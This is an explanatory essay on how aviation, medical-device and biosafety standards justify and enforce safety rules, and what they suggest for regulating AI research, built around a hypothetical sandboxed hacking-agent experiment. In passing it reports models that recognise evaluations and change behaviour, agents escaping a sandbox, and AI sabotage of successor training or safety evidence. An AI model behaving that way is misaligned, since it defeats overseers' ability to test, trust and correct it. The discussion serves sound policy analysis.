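# Safety-critical engineering standards and the case for binding rules on AI research

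## What it means to regulate AI research, and two ways to justify a rule

Regulating AI research means setting rules for what researchers do before a product exists: training models, running experiments, testing dangerous abilities, using models to do further research, and publishing. Much of the world's safety regulation developed in other fields, around activities that engineers call safety-critical because a failure can kill or injure people or cause other severe losses. Makers of aircraft and medical devices must show that a system is safe before the public depends on it. A computer scientist ordinarily needs neither a licence nor safety evidence to begin an experiment, and the field relies on publication and peer review (other researchers' judgement of a paper) to sort good work from bad. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether AI research can continue this way.

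### One experiment and two opening questions

Suppose a laboratory wants to train an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, and then measure how well it can break into computers. The purpose may be wholly defensive, to learn what the model could do for a criminal before a criminal finds out. An agent could plausibly have this ability, since one finished in the top 5% of teams at a big cybersecurity contest in 2025, according to *International report maps AI safety landscape*, Vietnam Investment Review's account of a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

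An aviation safety engineer who saw the plan would first ask what could go wrong and who would get hurt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that engineers in safety-critical fields commonly list the hazards, and how each could lead to harm, before they argue that anything is safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, similarly describe engineers as finding the hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and then suggesting ways to reduce the total risk. For the hacking experiment, the list might include an agent that escapes the test network and attacks a stranger's machine, a thief who copies the trained model, an employee who misuses it, and a published method that others could follow. The engineer would want a barrier against each hazard and evidence that the barrier works.

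A computer scientist would more likely begin by asking what the experiment could show. They would want to know whether the agent had already seen the test problems during training, what its score should be compared with, and whether another laboratory could repeat the result. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors similar questions in a checklist. One example in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) is whether authors have included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results.

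Computer scientists also care about harm. The current NeurIPS handbook (2026) tells contributors to consider whether anyone could foreseeably use their technology to harm, injure or kill people. But the checklist is part of the paper template. Its designers hoped this would prompt authors to think early, and perhaps it does. Still, an author who opens the template to write up results may have trained and tested the agent months before, whereas an engineer asks about harm while planning the experiment.

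### The terms the example needs

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter, into an application that people can use. A model learns through training, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs improve by some measure. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which is why theft is on the engineer's list.

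In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring program rewards success, and the algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), the method works best with a well-defined environment and set of actions, large-scale practice, and designers who treat safety and evaluation as properties of the whole system instead of filters to add afterwards. Break-in exercises suit the method technically because a laboratory can set up thousands of dummy machines with known flaws, and a short script can check whether the agent reached a hidden file. But a hurried team could put off the safety work and still get rising scores.

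The meaning of "agent" is less settled. In the Singapore document, it means an AI that makes plans, adapts over many steps and acts on its surroundings (by creating files, acting on the web or delegating to other agents) with little or no human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds no widely accepted definition, and describes this as a problem for both regulators and researchers trying to replicate one another's work. It builds on a proposal to grade systems along a spectrum with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. A rule for "agents" would have to specify how much of each component makes a system an agent.

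An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In the hacking experiment, it takes place in a sandbox, an isolated group of computers with no route to the internet or the laboratory's other systems, where the agent can attack only dummy targets. The sandbox is an engineered system and can have faults, as can the measurement. Vietnam Investment Review reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to match. A reassuring score may therefore reflect little more than how the model behaves under test.

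A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so the label passes to newer models every few months. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, without release to customers. For example, if the hacking agent performs well, the laboratory's staff may use it to look for flaws in the company's own software, where it acts on real systems even though no customer has used it. One of the gravest scenarios in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, is sabotage by an AI system. Anthropic expects this scenario to be most relevant in the near term to systems used heavily within AI companies, where they might manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. Lawyers have not yet settled whether the European Union's AI Act covers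 internal deployment, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

Internal deployment shows why it matters whether a rule covers research conduct or products. A rule about products takes effect when someone outside the laboratory receives the system, but the escape, the theft, the employee's misuse and the published recipe can all happen before a release or without one. A rule about research conduct would apply earlier, when the laboratory decides whether to train the agent, how to design the sandbox, how staff may use the agent and what to publish.

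### Norms, standards and binding rules

People use "rule" loosely, and much of the dispute over AI research is about how binding rules should be. A norm is an expectation that a community shares and enforces mainly through reputation and peer judgement. A standard is a written specification of how to do a piece of work or what evidence it needs, and it binds only when a law, contract or institution requires it. Those subject to a binding rule cannot drop it at will and face a penalty if they break it.

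One requirement can pass through all of these forms. At first, security researchers might simply expect one another to isolate hacking tests, and think less of a colleague who does not. Later, a committee might write down what counts as isolation and how to check it. A funder could then require compliance with that document in its grant contracts, or a legislature could write it into a statute and set a fine for violations. The technical content might hardly change, while the penalty for ignoring it grows from an awkward conversation to a lost grant or a court case.

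### Reasons from inside the field and reasons from outside it

An internal justification for a rule is based on aims researchers already hold, such as sound evidence and competent work. An external justification is based on the interests and rights of people outside the field, whether or not researchers accept it.

The same rule often has both an internal and an external justification. One example is the requirement to isolate the hacking agent and record everything it does. The internal reason is that an agent with an open internet connection might look up the solution to an exercise. Its score would then measure its skill at searching, and without a record nobody could tell. A researcher who cares only about good measurement should accept this reason. The external reason is that the agent might break into a hospital's server. The patients never agreed to the experiment, and they are entitled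 to protection whether or not anyone cares about measurement.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a largely internal argument. It takes principles from safety engineering and from the study of organisations that run hazardous operations with few accidents, and recasts them as requirements of good evidence: specific documentation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and several layers of safety checks. A researcher who reports that a model does *not* do something dangerous is claiming an absence, and a half-hearted search is weak evidence for that claim. The paper also appeals to precaution and invites the public to take part as "extended peers". Actual arguments tend to mix the two kinds of reason.

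The two kinds of reason can support different rules on publication. If the laboratory withholds the trained agent and the details of its training, it protects strangers from copycats but also stops other researchers from checking the result. NeurIPS wants every submission to include enough information for others to reproduce the results, but it also wants safeguards on the release of models with a high risk of misuse. The case for secrecy here rests almost entirely on protecting people outside the field, so internal reasons alone would do little to justify it.

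### Who enforces the rule is a separate question

Whether a rule's justification is internal or external does not determine whether researchers or the state enforce it. Existing rules include examples of every combination. Self-regulation means rules that a field or company writes and enforces for itself, whatever their justification.

| | The field or company enforces it | The state enforces it |
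|---|---|---|
| **Internal reason** | A conference's reproducibility checklist | Research-misconduct rules tied to public funding |
| **External reason** | A company's own safety framework | Human-subjects law |

The checklist began in 2019 as part of a NeurIPS programme on reproducibility. In 2021 the conference's chairs combined it with questions about ethics and effects on society, so only the reproducibility part clearly belongs under internal reasons. Authors must complete the checklist, and the conference can reject a paper without considering its merits if it fails the submission requirements. The answers themselves constrain authors much less. Beygelzimer and colleagues told authors that "no" was an acceptable answer to some questions and would not be a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS still gives its reviewers nearly the same advice in 2026. So authors have to disclose whether they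 shared their code, but may often decline to share it. Self-regulation can be stricter than this. The conference may revoke a paper's publication status and inform the authors' home institutions if they breach its code of ethics, and an individual author cannot opt out of that and still publish there.

Misconduct rules protect much the same thing, the reliability of the scientific record, but a government agency enforces them. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across science and engineering, defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Since December 2025, the definition has expressly included misconduct committed with AI tools, under NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025). An act counts only if it departs significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community,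 according to *Research misconduct*, a page from NSF's Office of Inspector General. Researchers' own practices therefore set the standard, but NSF imposes the penalties, which range from a letter of reprimand to the end of a grant and debarment, or exclusion from federal awards, according to its *Award Administration Disputes and Misconduct*.

This rule does not fit the table perfectly either. The inspector general also mentions taxpayers' money and public trust, and the parallel rule for health research in the Code of Federal Regulations includes the public's health and safety among its purposes. Still, under this definition, a grant-holder would commit misconduct by inventing the hacking agent's scores, but not by honestly reporting the scores of an agent that had escaped. NSF's rule would not cover a company that paid for the whole experiment itself.

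Anthropic's framework is the opposite, in that its stated concern is catastrophic risk to the world at large and the company calls it voluntary. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, 11 others have followed, and some regulation now builds on these frameworks. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

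That argument may be right. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises a company will not follow, although it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Either way, the company could rewrite the commitment because it was self-imposed. The framework is therefore not a binding rule on the definition above, even though it contains detailed undertakings and plans for outside review. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers.

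Human-subjects law combines external reasons with state power. The main US rules, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the Code of Federal Regulations, apply to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. According to the US health department (HHS), they draw largely on the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles, and are meant to give basic protection to the people researchers study. A review board must approve a study before it starts, and for federally supported work the institution must certify that approval to the agency. Computing researchers also need this review when they study people.

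The hacking experiment would probably not qualify. The law defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information, through contact with the person or from identifiable private records, and a sandbox of dummy machines contains no such person. If the agent escaped, it might harm bystanders, whom the law can leave out even though it was built on concern for people outside the research profession.

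Proposals for governing AI research differ on why rules are needed and who should enforce them. Some people hold that researchers should bind themselves to rules, because safety is part of good research. Others hold that outsiders must set the rules, because outsiders bear the risk. A third group would leave research free and have the law regulate only how people use it.

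## How aviation and medical-device standards show that a system is safe enough

No aircraft or drug-delivery device is free of risk, so regulators need a way to decide how much risk is acceptable. The National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level changes with circumstances. The Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would accept today. At the 2022 accident rate, a person could take a jet flight every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

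Aviation and medical-device standards set out what evidence a maker needs to show that a design is on the right side of that line. (Test flights and clinical trials, which come before general use, have rules of their own.)

### Hazards and probabilities in aviation

The safety assessment of a new airliner usually follows ARP4761A, a guideline from the engineering society SAE International. It starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers go through the aircraft's functions, such as braking or displaying altitude, and work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), often called AC 25.1309-1B, advises manufacturers to do this early and update it as the design develops.

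Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, use the small example of an experimental system that detects what kind of light is plugged into an aircraft's shared computers. If it detects nothing, the cabin lights stay off, which they rate as having no safety effect because the emergency lights are bright enough. They rate the same failure in the emergency lights as hazardous. If the system mistakes another device for a light and drives current through it, it could start a fire, which they rate as catastrophic. The rating therefore depends on what the software controls, and one program can have several ratings.

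The FAA sorts failures into five classes by severity. A catastrophic failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous failure might kill or seriously injure a few people, or overload the crew so badly that they could not do their work reliably. A major failure may cause distress and some injuries. Minor failures cause discomfort or a little extra work, and failures in the last class have no effect on safety.

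Aviation standards require failures with worse effects to be rarer. A catastrophic failure condition (a dangerous state that one or more failures could produce) must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. This limit applies to each condition separately, and an aircraft can have many, though people often take it as a limit for the whole aircraft.

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left an allowance of one in ten million for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance equally:

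10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet. A hundred such conditions would cause an average of nine catastrophes. The FAA states that these values are not accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service.

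With narrow exceptions, the design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. Designers therefore add backups, and must then account for backups that fail unnoticed. Suppose the main part fails once in a million flight hours, and the chance that the backup is already dead when the crew needs it is 1 in 1,000. The combined probability is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which just meets the limit. If the main part failed ten times as often, the chance of a dead backup would have to fall to 1 in 10,000, perhaps through more frequent checks.

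Multiplying the two failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. A single fire, leaking pipe or mistake in a shared requirement could disable both parts. If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure.

### From requirement to code to test

These probabilities suit parts that wear out, but a software error is present from the first flight and causes harm when certain conditions occur. One computer would take about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours, and the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. It allows manufacturers to rely instead on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. Systems whose failure would be more severe need more of this work.

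The main document for software is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA completed in 2011. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, DO-178C is an acceptable way to meet the certification rules, and a developer who uses it should satisfy every objective for the software's level. An objective is a result the developer has to show, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) gives the number of objectives at each level, and the table lists these numbers beside the FAA's limits.

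| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Upper limit for each such failure condition, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | About 1 in 1 billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | About 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | About 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | No limit | 0 |

The biggest increase in objectives is from level D to level C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the argument behind each level. At level D, the developer shows mainly that the software's high-level requirements reflect what the wider system needs, and that the finished program meets them. At level C, the developer must also write detailed low-level requirements and show that the design and the code follow from them. Level B adds seven objectives, and level A adds two more. Of the seven at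 level B, three concern compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three concern whether the work can be verified, and one concerns the thoroughness of testing.

A level A developer needs many more independent checks than a level B developer, even though those counts are almost the same for the two levels. In an independent check, someone other than the author of an item verifies it. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts 33 objectives that require independence at level A, 21 at B, 8 at C and 5 at D. Other published counts are three lower at every level, so the increase from C to A is the same.

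Developers also have to trace each requirement down to the code and the tests, and each piece of code back up to a requirement. Take reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing and could be disastrous in the air. A system requirement might be that it engages only on the ground. The software requirement beneath it might be that it engages only if the wheels are bearing weight and the pilot has pulled the lever. Developers would link that to a more detailed requirement, a few lines of code and a set of tests. They can follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented and up to find code that no requirement calls for.

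Engineers then measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests exercised. According to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017), a gap in coverage indicates that a requirement is missing or that the program has behaviour nobody specified. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) sets out how the coverage requirements get stricter from level D to level A. Level D requires none. At level C, the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

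Suppose a programmer types "or" where the reverse-thrust requirement has "and":

| Weight on wheels | Lever pulled | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Deploys | Deploys |
| No | No | Stays shut | Stays shut |
| No | Yes | Stays shut | Deploys |
| Yes | No | Stays shut | Deploys |

The test in the first row can run every statement, and the first two rows together make the decision come out both true and false. The faulty program passes both tests. Level A coverage also requires the last two rows, and the third row would expose a program that deploys reverse thrust in flight. A careful tester might well have thought of that case anyway, but the coverage rule requires testing it.

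All this shows that software does what its requirements specify. Holloway and Graydon stress that a separate safety assessment determines whether those requirements are safe. That assessment also sets the software's level, so if engineers underrate a hazard, the software gets less scrutiny than it needs. Holloway and Graydon also had trouble finding out why particular objectives are sufficient. The committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on why.

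Ribeiro and colleagues cite literature that links no significant accident to the use of the DO-178 standards. This record is encouraging, but backup systems, pilot training and maintenance also help prevent accidents, so it cannot show how much DO-178C contributes. Software can also meet its requirements and still contribute to a crash, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The Therac-25 accidents

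Medical software came under scrutiny after it killed people. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for cancer treatment, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three died from their injuries.

Earlier models had hardware interlocks that stopped the beam from firing in an unsafe set-up, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. The machine could deliver either electrons or X-rays, and X-ray mode used a far stronger beam with a metal target in its path. If an operator chose the wrong mode and corrected the entry within a few seconds, the software could miss the correction and fire the strong beam without the target. The older Therac-20 had the same software fault, but its interlocks prevented injuries.

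The company's 1983 hazard analysis left out software errors on the grounds that testing had already reduced them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the best-known investigation in 1993, warned against blaming the accidents on one coding mistake. In their account, the company trusted the software too much, removed independent protection and was slow to believe reports from hospitals.

### How medical-device makers manage risk

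Today a device maker would normally follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to it, and from the harm itself. A strong radiation beam is a hazard. A patient lying under it without the target in place is in a hazardous situation, and the burn is the harm. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which engineers often split in two:

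probability of harm = probability of the hazardous situation × probability that the situation leads to harm

ISO 14971 requires a medical-device manufacturer to decide what risk it will accept before it sees the results. The standard has no equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, so each company sets its own criteria, in light of regulations and the state of the art, and must be able to defend them. This gives device makers more freedom than aircraft makers have, which makes some sense because devices range from thermometers to heart valves.

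For each unacceptable risk, the company should first try to make the design inherently safer, then add protective measures such as alarms and cut-offs, and only then rely on warnings and training. It must verify that each control is in place and works, and check whether the control creates new risks. If the risk that remains, called the residual risk, is still above the criteria and further controls are impractical, the company may argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. The FAA's probability limits have no similar exception based on the value of a flight.

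IEC 62304 covers the software. As amended in 2015, it has three classes:

- Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk.
- Class B software could, but the worst result would be a non-serious injury.
- Class C software could contribute to death or serious injury.

When a company assigns the software's safety class, it must assume that the software will fail. It may count protection outside the software, such as a hardware interlock, but not its confidence in its programmers. Under this rule, AECL could not have left software errors out of its analysis. Until the company assigns a class, the requirements for class C apply. Software in all three classes needs written requirements, system testing and control of changes. Class B adds a documented architecture and verification of each software unit, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit.

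Neither standard is itself law in the United States. The binding rule is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026 and requires device manufacturers to follow another international standard, ISO 13485. ISO 13485 covers how a company runs its design, production, purchasing and complaints, and it requires risk management throughout. It refers to ISO 14971 for how to do this, but the FDA did not make ISO 14971 compulsory. The new rule also removed an exemption that had let companies withhold their internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews from FDA inspectors.

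### One infusion-pump hazard from start to finish

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at the rate a nurse enters. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with these pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. One known software problem is "key bounce", in which the pump registers a single key press as several. The example below uses invented numbers but follows the steps in the standards.

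A company designing a pump for strong painkillers lists "too much drug" as a hazard and key bounce as one of its causes. When a nurse presses 5, the contacts inside the key may touch twice. If the software counts two presses, the pump runs at 55 millilitres an hour instead of 5. The patient gets eleven times the intended dose and may stop breathing. Because the patient could die, the software is in class C if nothing outside it protects against the overdose.

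The team writes two requirements. The software must treat repeated contacts of the same key within 50 milliseconds as one press, and a separate controller must stop the motor and sound an alarm if the rate goes above 20 millilitres an hour, the company's maximum for this drug. The controller has its own processor and measures the motor's speed. If it read the rate from the main program instead, it would rely on the same wrong number. Aircraft designers face the same problem when a single cause can make both a system and its backup fail.

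Each requirement gets a reference number that links it to the hazard, the code and a test. One test simulates contacts 10, 49 and 51 milliseconds apart and checks how many presses the software counts. Another simulates a nurse who intends to enter 55 and presses the key twice, 150 milliseconds apart. This second test is necessary because if the filter discarded genuine presses, a patient who needed 11 millilitres of another drug might get 1. To test the controller, an engineer makes the main program request 55 and confirms that the motor stops.

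However, the controller does not catch wrong rates below the limit of 20. If the nurse enters 1 and the pump reads 11, the patient again gets eleven times the intended dose. The main software could therefore still contribute to a death, so it stays in class C. The team adds a screen that shows the rate in large figures and makes the nurse confirm it with a different key. In a trial on a mock ward, nurses miss a wrong figure 3 times in 100.

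The team can now estimate the residual risk. Suppose hospitals make 20 million entries a year, one in 10 million still produces a doubled digit, and half of those fall below the controller's limit:

20,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/2 × 3/100 = 0.03 overdoses a year

That is about one overdose in 33 years. If the company had decided at the start to accept no more than one in 50 years from any single cause, the team would have to change the design, perhaps by replacing the keypad with a dial. If the limit was one in 20 years, the company could accept the risk and record why. The true rate could be higher than the estimate, because tired nurses on a real ward may miss more than 3 in 100. The estimate also leaves out the chance that the filter's own code is wrong. Nobody has a reliable number for that, so the company relies on class C design and testing.

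Two years later, the purchasing department finds a cheaper keypad that fits the same socket, but its contacts can bounce for 80 milliseconds. Under change control, an engineer has to check what the part affects before anyone approves it. The engineer follows the links from the keypad to the 50-millisecond requirement and then to the risk of an overdose. The team raises the filter to 100 milliseconds, repeats the tests (including the one that checks whether a nurse can still enter 55 on purpose), updates the risk file and decides whether the change needs a new submission to the FDA. If a hospital later reports a doubled digit, the company has to reopen the file and check whether the one-in-10-million figure was wrong.

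### What the two fields share

Makers of aircraft and infusion pumps use similar methods to show that their products are safe. Engineers in both fields start by identifying hazards and design the product to address them, since a separate controller is much easier to add to a design on paper than to a finished pump. They also need more evidence when the possible harm is more severe, so a company does not have to test an airliner's reading light as rigorously as its flight controls.

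Both fields also require someone other than the author to check the work, though to different degrees. DO-178C lists the objectives that need independent verification. IEC 62304 has no comparable list, and for medical devices more of the independent checking comes from outside the design team. ISO 13485 bars auditors from auditing their own work, and FDA staff inspect manufacturers and review many devices before sale.

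Manufacturers still have duties after approval. According to the FAA, anyone who modifies a certified aircraft must at least assess whether the existing safety analysis still holds, as the pump maker had to do for its keypad. US rules also require manufacturers to report incidents. An aircraft maker has 24 hours to report certain kinds of failure once it has established that one occurred. A device maker has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction, and five working days if the danger requires urgent action.

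Finally, a named person or body can stop the work. The FAA can refuse to certify a design and can ground a fleet already flying, and the FDA can keep a device off the market or order a recall. ISO 13485 forbids a device company from releasing a product until the planned checks are complete, and requires it to record who authorised the release.

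## What other fields require of an experiment before approval

Standards for finished products offer little guidance on the first test flight or the first patient. A manufacturer cannot yet prove that its product is safe, because the experiment is part of how it finds out. Aviation and medical regulators therefore accept much weaker evidence and limit who could get hurt. Biologists have a further problem, because a microbe can escape from the laboratory.

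### Test flights

Engineers can test a wing in a wind tunnel or run an engine on a stand without an airworthiness certificate, but the aircraft needs one to fly. For a new design, this is usually an experimental certificate. *Airworthiness Certificates* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists the permitted purposes, which include research and development, flights to show that a design meets the rules, crew training, air shows, racing, and flying an aircraft that amateurs built for their own education or recreation.

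The application for a research certificate is short. The applicant states the purpose of the experiment, the expected number of flights or hours and the areas it will cover, and supplies drawings or photographs of the aircraft. After an inspection, the FAA can ask for anything else it needs to protect the general public. These requirements include nothing like the one-in-a-billion calculation for an airliner. The certificate lasts up to three years before renewal, and the FAA can suspend or revoke it sooner.

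The FAA relies more on controlling where the aircraft goes. Under the June 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations, pilots may conduct flight tests only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. An experimental aircraft must stay inside an area the FAA assigns until someone has shown that it is controllable at all its normal speeds and in every planned manoeuvre, and has no hazardous characteristics. Without special permission, it must also fly by day under visual flight rules and keep away from densely populated areas and congested airways. The operator must tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental, so they can decline to fly. The limits on location protect people on the ground, who are not given that choice.

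This protection has gaps. The FAA has said that it cannot give discrete definitions of terms like "densely populated area". The Experimental Aircraft Association, a group for people who build and fly their own aircraft, explains in *Are homebuilt aircraft allowed to operate over densely populated areas?* that the usual operating limitations allow flights over these areas in most situations. A pilot can cross a city high enough that an engine failure would not endanger anyone on the ground, and can fly lower to take off or land. According to the FAA's *MOSAIC Fact Sheet*, since 24 July 2026 the agency has also been able to let certain experimental aircraft fly over densely populated areas in every phase of flight.

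The FAA's rule *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025) bases the rigour of certification on how far an operation exposes the public to risk, so an aircraft with wider privileges needs more evidence. This applies even among experimental aircraft. The eCFR's *Experimental airworthiness certificates* normally requires a manufacturer to fly an experimental aircraft for at least 50 hours before using it for sales demonstrations or to train customers' crews. Five hours are enough if the aircraft is an altered version of a certified type.

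### Medical-device trials

A company can run an infusion pump into a beaker of water, or ship it for tests on laboratory animals, without asking the FDA for permission. The FDA's trial rules, in the eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, list "optimum freedom for scientific investigators" as one of their purposes, as far as public health, safety and ethics allow.

The requirements increase sharply when the company wants to study the device's safety or effectiveness in people. An investigational device exemption, or IDE, lets it ship an unapproved device for that purpose. The requirements for getting one depend on whether the device poses "significant risk", meaning a potential for serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare. The definition lists implants, life-supporting devices and devices of substantial importance in diagnosis or treatment, and also covers any other device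 with the same potential.

The sponsor, usually the manufacturer, makes the first judgement of risk. The institution's review board then makes its own and can overrule the sponsor. The FDA makes the final decision, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2022). Its examples of lower-risk devices include low-power lasers for pain and jaundice monitors for infants. The same device can be judged differently in different studies, because the judgement should rest on the proposed use and not on the device alone, as Stanford University's *medical devices* guidance notes.

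If the device poses significant risk, both the review board and the FDA must clear the study. The sponsor submits a protocol, an analysis of the added risks to subjects and how it will reduce them, a description of how it makes the device, a monitoring plan and the consent forms. It must also report all earlier laboratory and animal tests, including unpublished ones with unfavourable results. If those tests did not follow the FDA's rules on good laboratory practice, it must explain why. A company is thus fairly free in the laboratory, but it may later have to account for its work. If the FDA does not object within 30 days of receiving the application, the study may begin, provided the review board has approved it.

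To study a lower-risk device, the sponsor needs the review board's approval, informed consent, proper labels, monitoring and records, but sends no application to the FDA. The College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #40 Research Studies Involving Investigational Medical Devices* notes that the study can go ahead without the FDA knowing about it. If the board wrongly accepts a low-risk rating, the study therefore proceeds without the FDA's involvement as well as without an application.

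The painkiller pump would very probably count as a significant-risk device, since an overdose could kill. But the trial on a mock ward probably would not need an investigational device exemption (IDE), because the rules define a subject as someone on whom the device is used or who serves as a comparison. Nurses typed numbers into the pump, but it was not connected to anyone.

The FDA can refuse a study if there is reason to believe that the risks outweigh the benefits to subjects and the value of the knowledge. It can also refuse a study that is scientifically unsound. A journal reviewer might object to unsound science on grounds internal to research, but there is also an external reason to refuse a badly designed trial, because it puts people at risk without producing useful knowledge.

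Several parties can stop a trial once it has started. If a sponsor determines that an unexpected effect poses an unreasonable risk, it must end the affected part of the trial within five working days, and no later than 15 working days after first hearing about the effect. It cannot resume a significant-risk study until both the board and the FDA agree to it. The FDA can also withdraw its approval, without waiting for a hearing if continued testing would put public health at unreasonable risk.

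### Asilomar and the rules for genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to try inserting DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria infected someone. Berg put off the experiment, and in 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources.

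About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and recommended that most of the work resume, with containment matched to its estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments wait. Containment would be partly physical, such as sealed cabinets and controlled airflow, and partly biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. An earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, had drawn attention to the danger of more basic habits such as mouth pipetting, in which a researcher sucks liquid into a glass tube by mouth.

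The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar approach into its *NIH Guidelines* in 1976. The guidelines require each institution to have an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, including two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. The committee must approve many experiments before they start. For others, researchers need only notify it when they begin, and a large class of low-risk work is exempt. A few experiments, such as making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to treat the disease it causes, also need approval from NIH itself.

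An institution that accepts NIH funding for this kind of research must apply the guidelines to all such research it does, including privately funded projects, or risk losing the NIH funding. A company with no NIH funding can follow them voluntarily. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory within city limits in 1977, after residents objected to experiments planned at Harvard.

Committees usually specify containment by biosafety level. The levels come from a manual by NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

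| Biosafety level | Typical organism | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that could create a spray or mist |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward, cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone, full-body air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, a shower on the way out |

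The manual is advisory, but a separate law covers the most dangerous organisms, regardless of who funds the work. It applies to a list of pathogens and toxins called "select agents", which includes anthrax and Ebola. Anyone who possesses one must register with the CDC or the US Department of Agriculture, pass security checks and accept inspections, even if they have not yet done any experiments with it.

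### What the accident record shows

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. The list includes accidents in weapons programmes and deliberate attacks, but accidents in research laboratories are the largest group. It excludes infections health workers caught while treating natural outbreaks.

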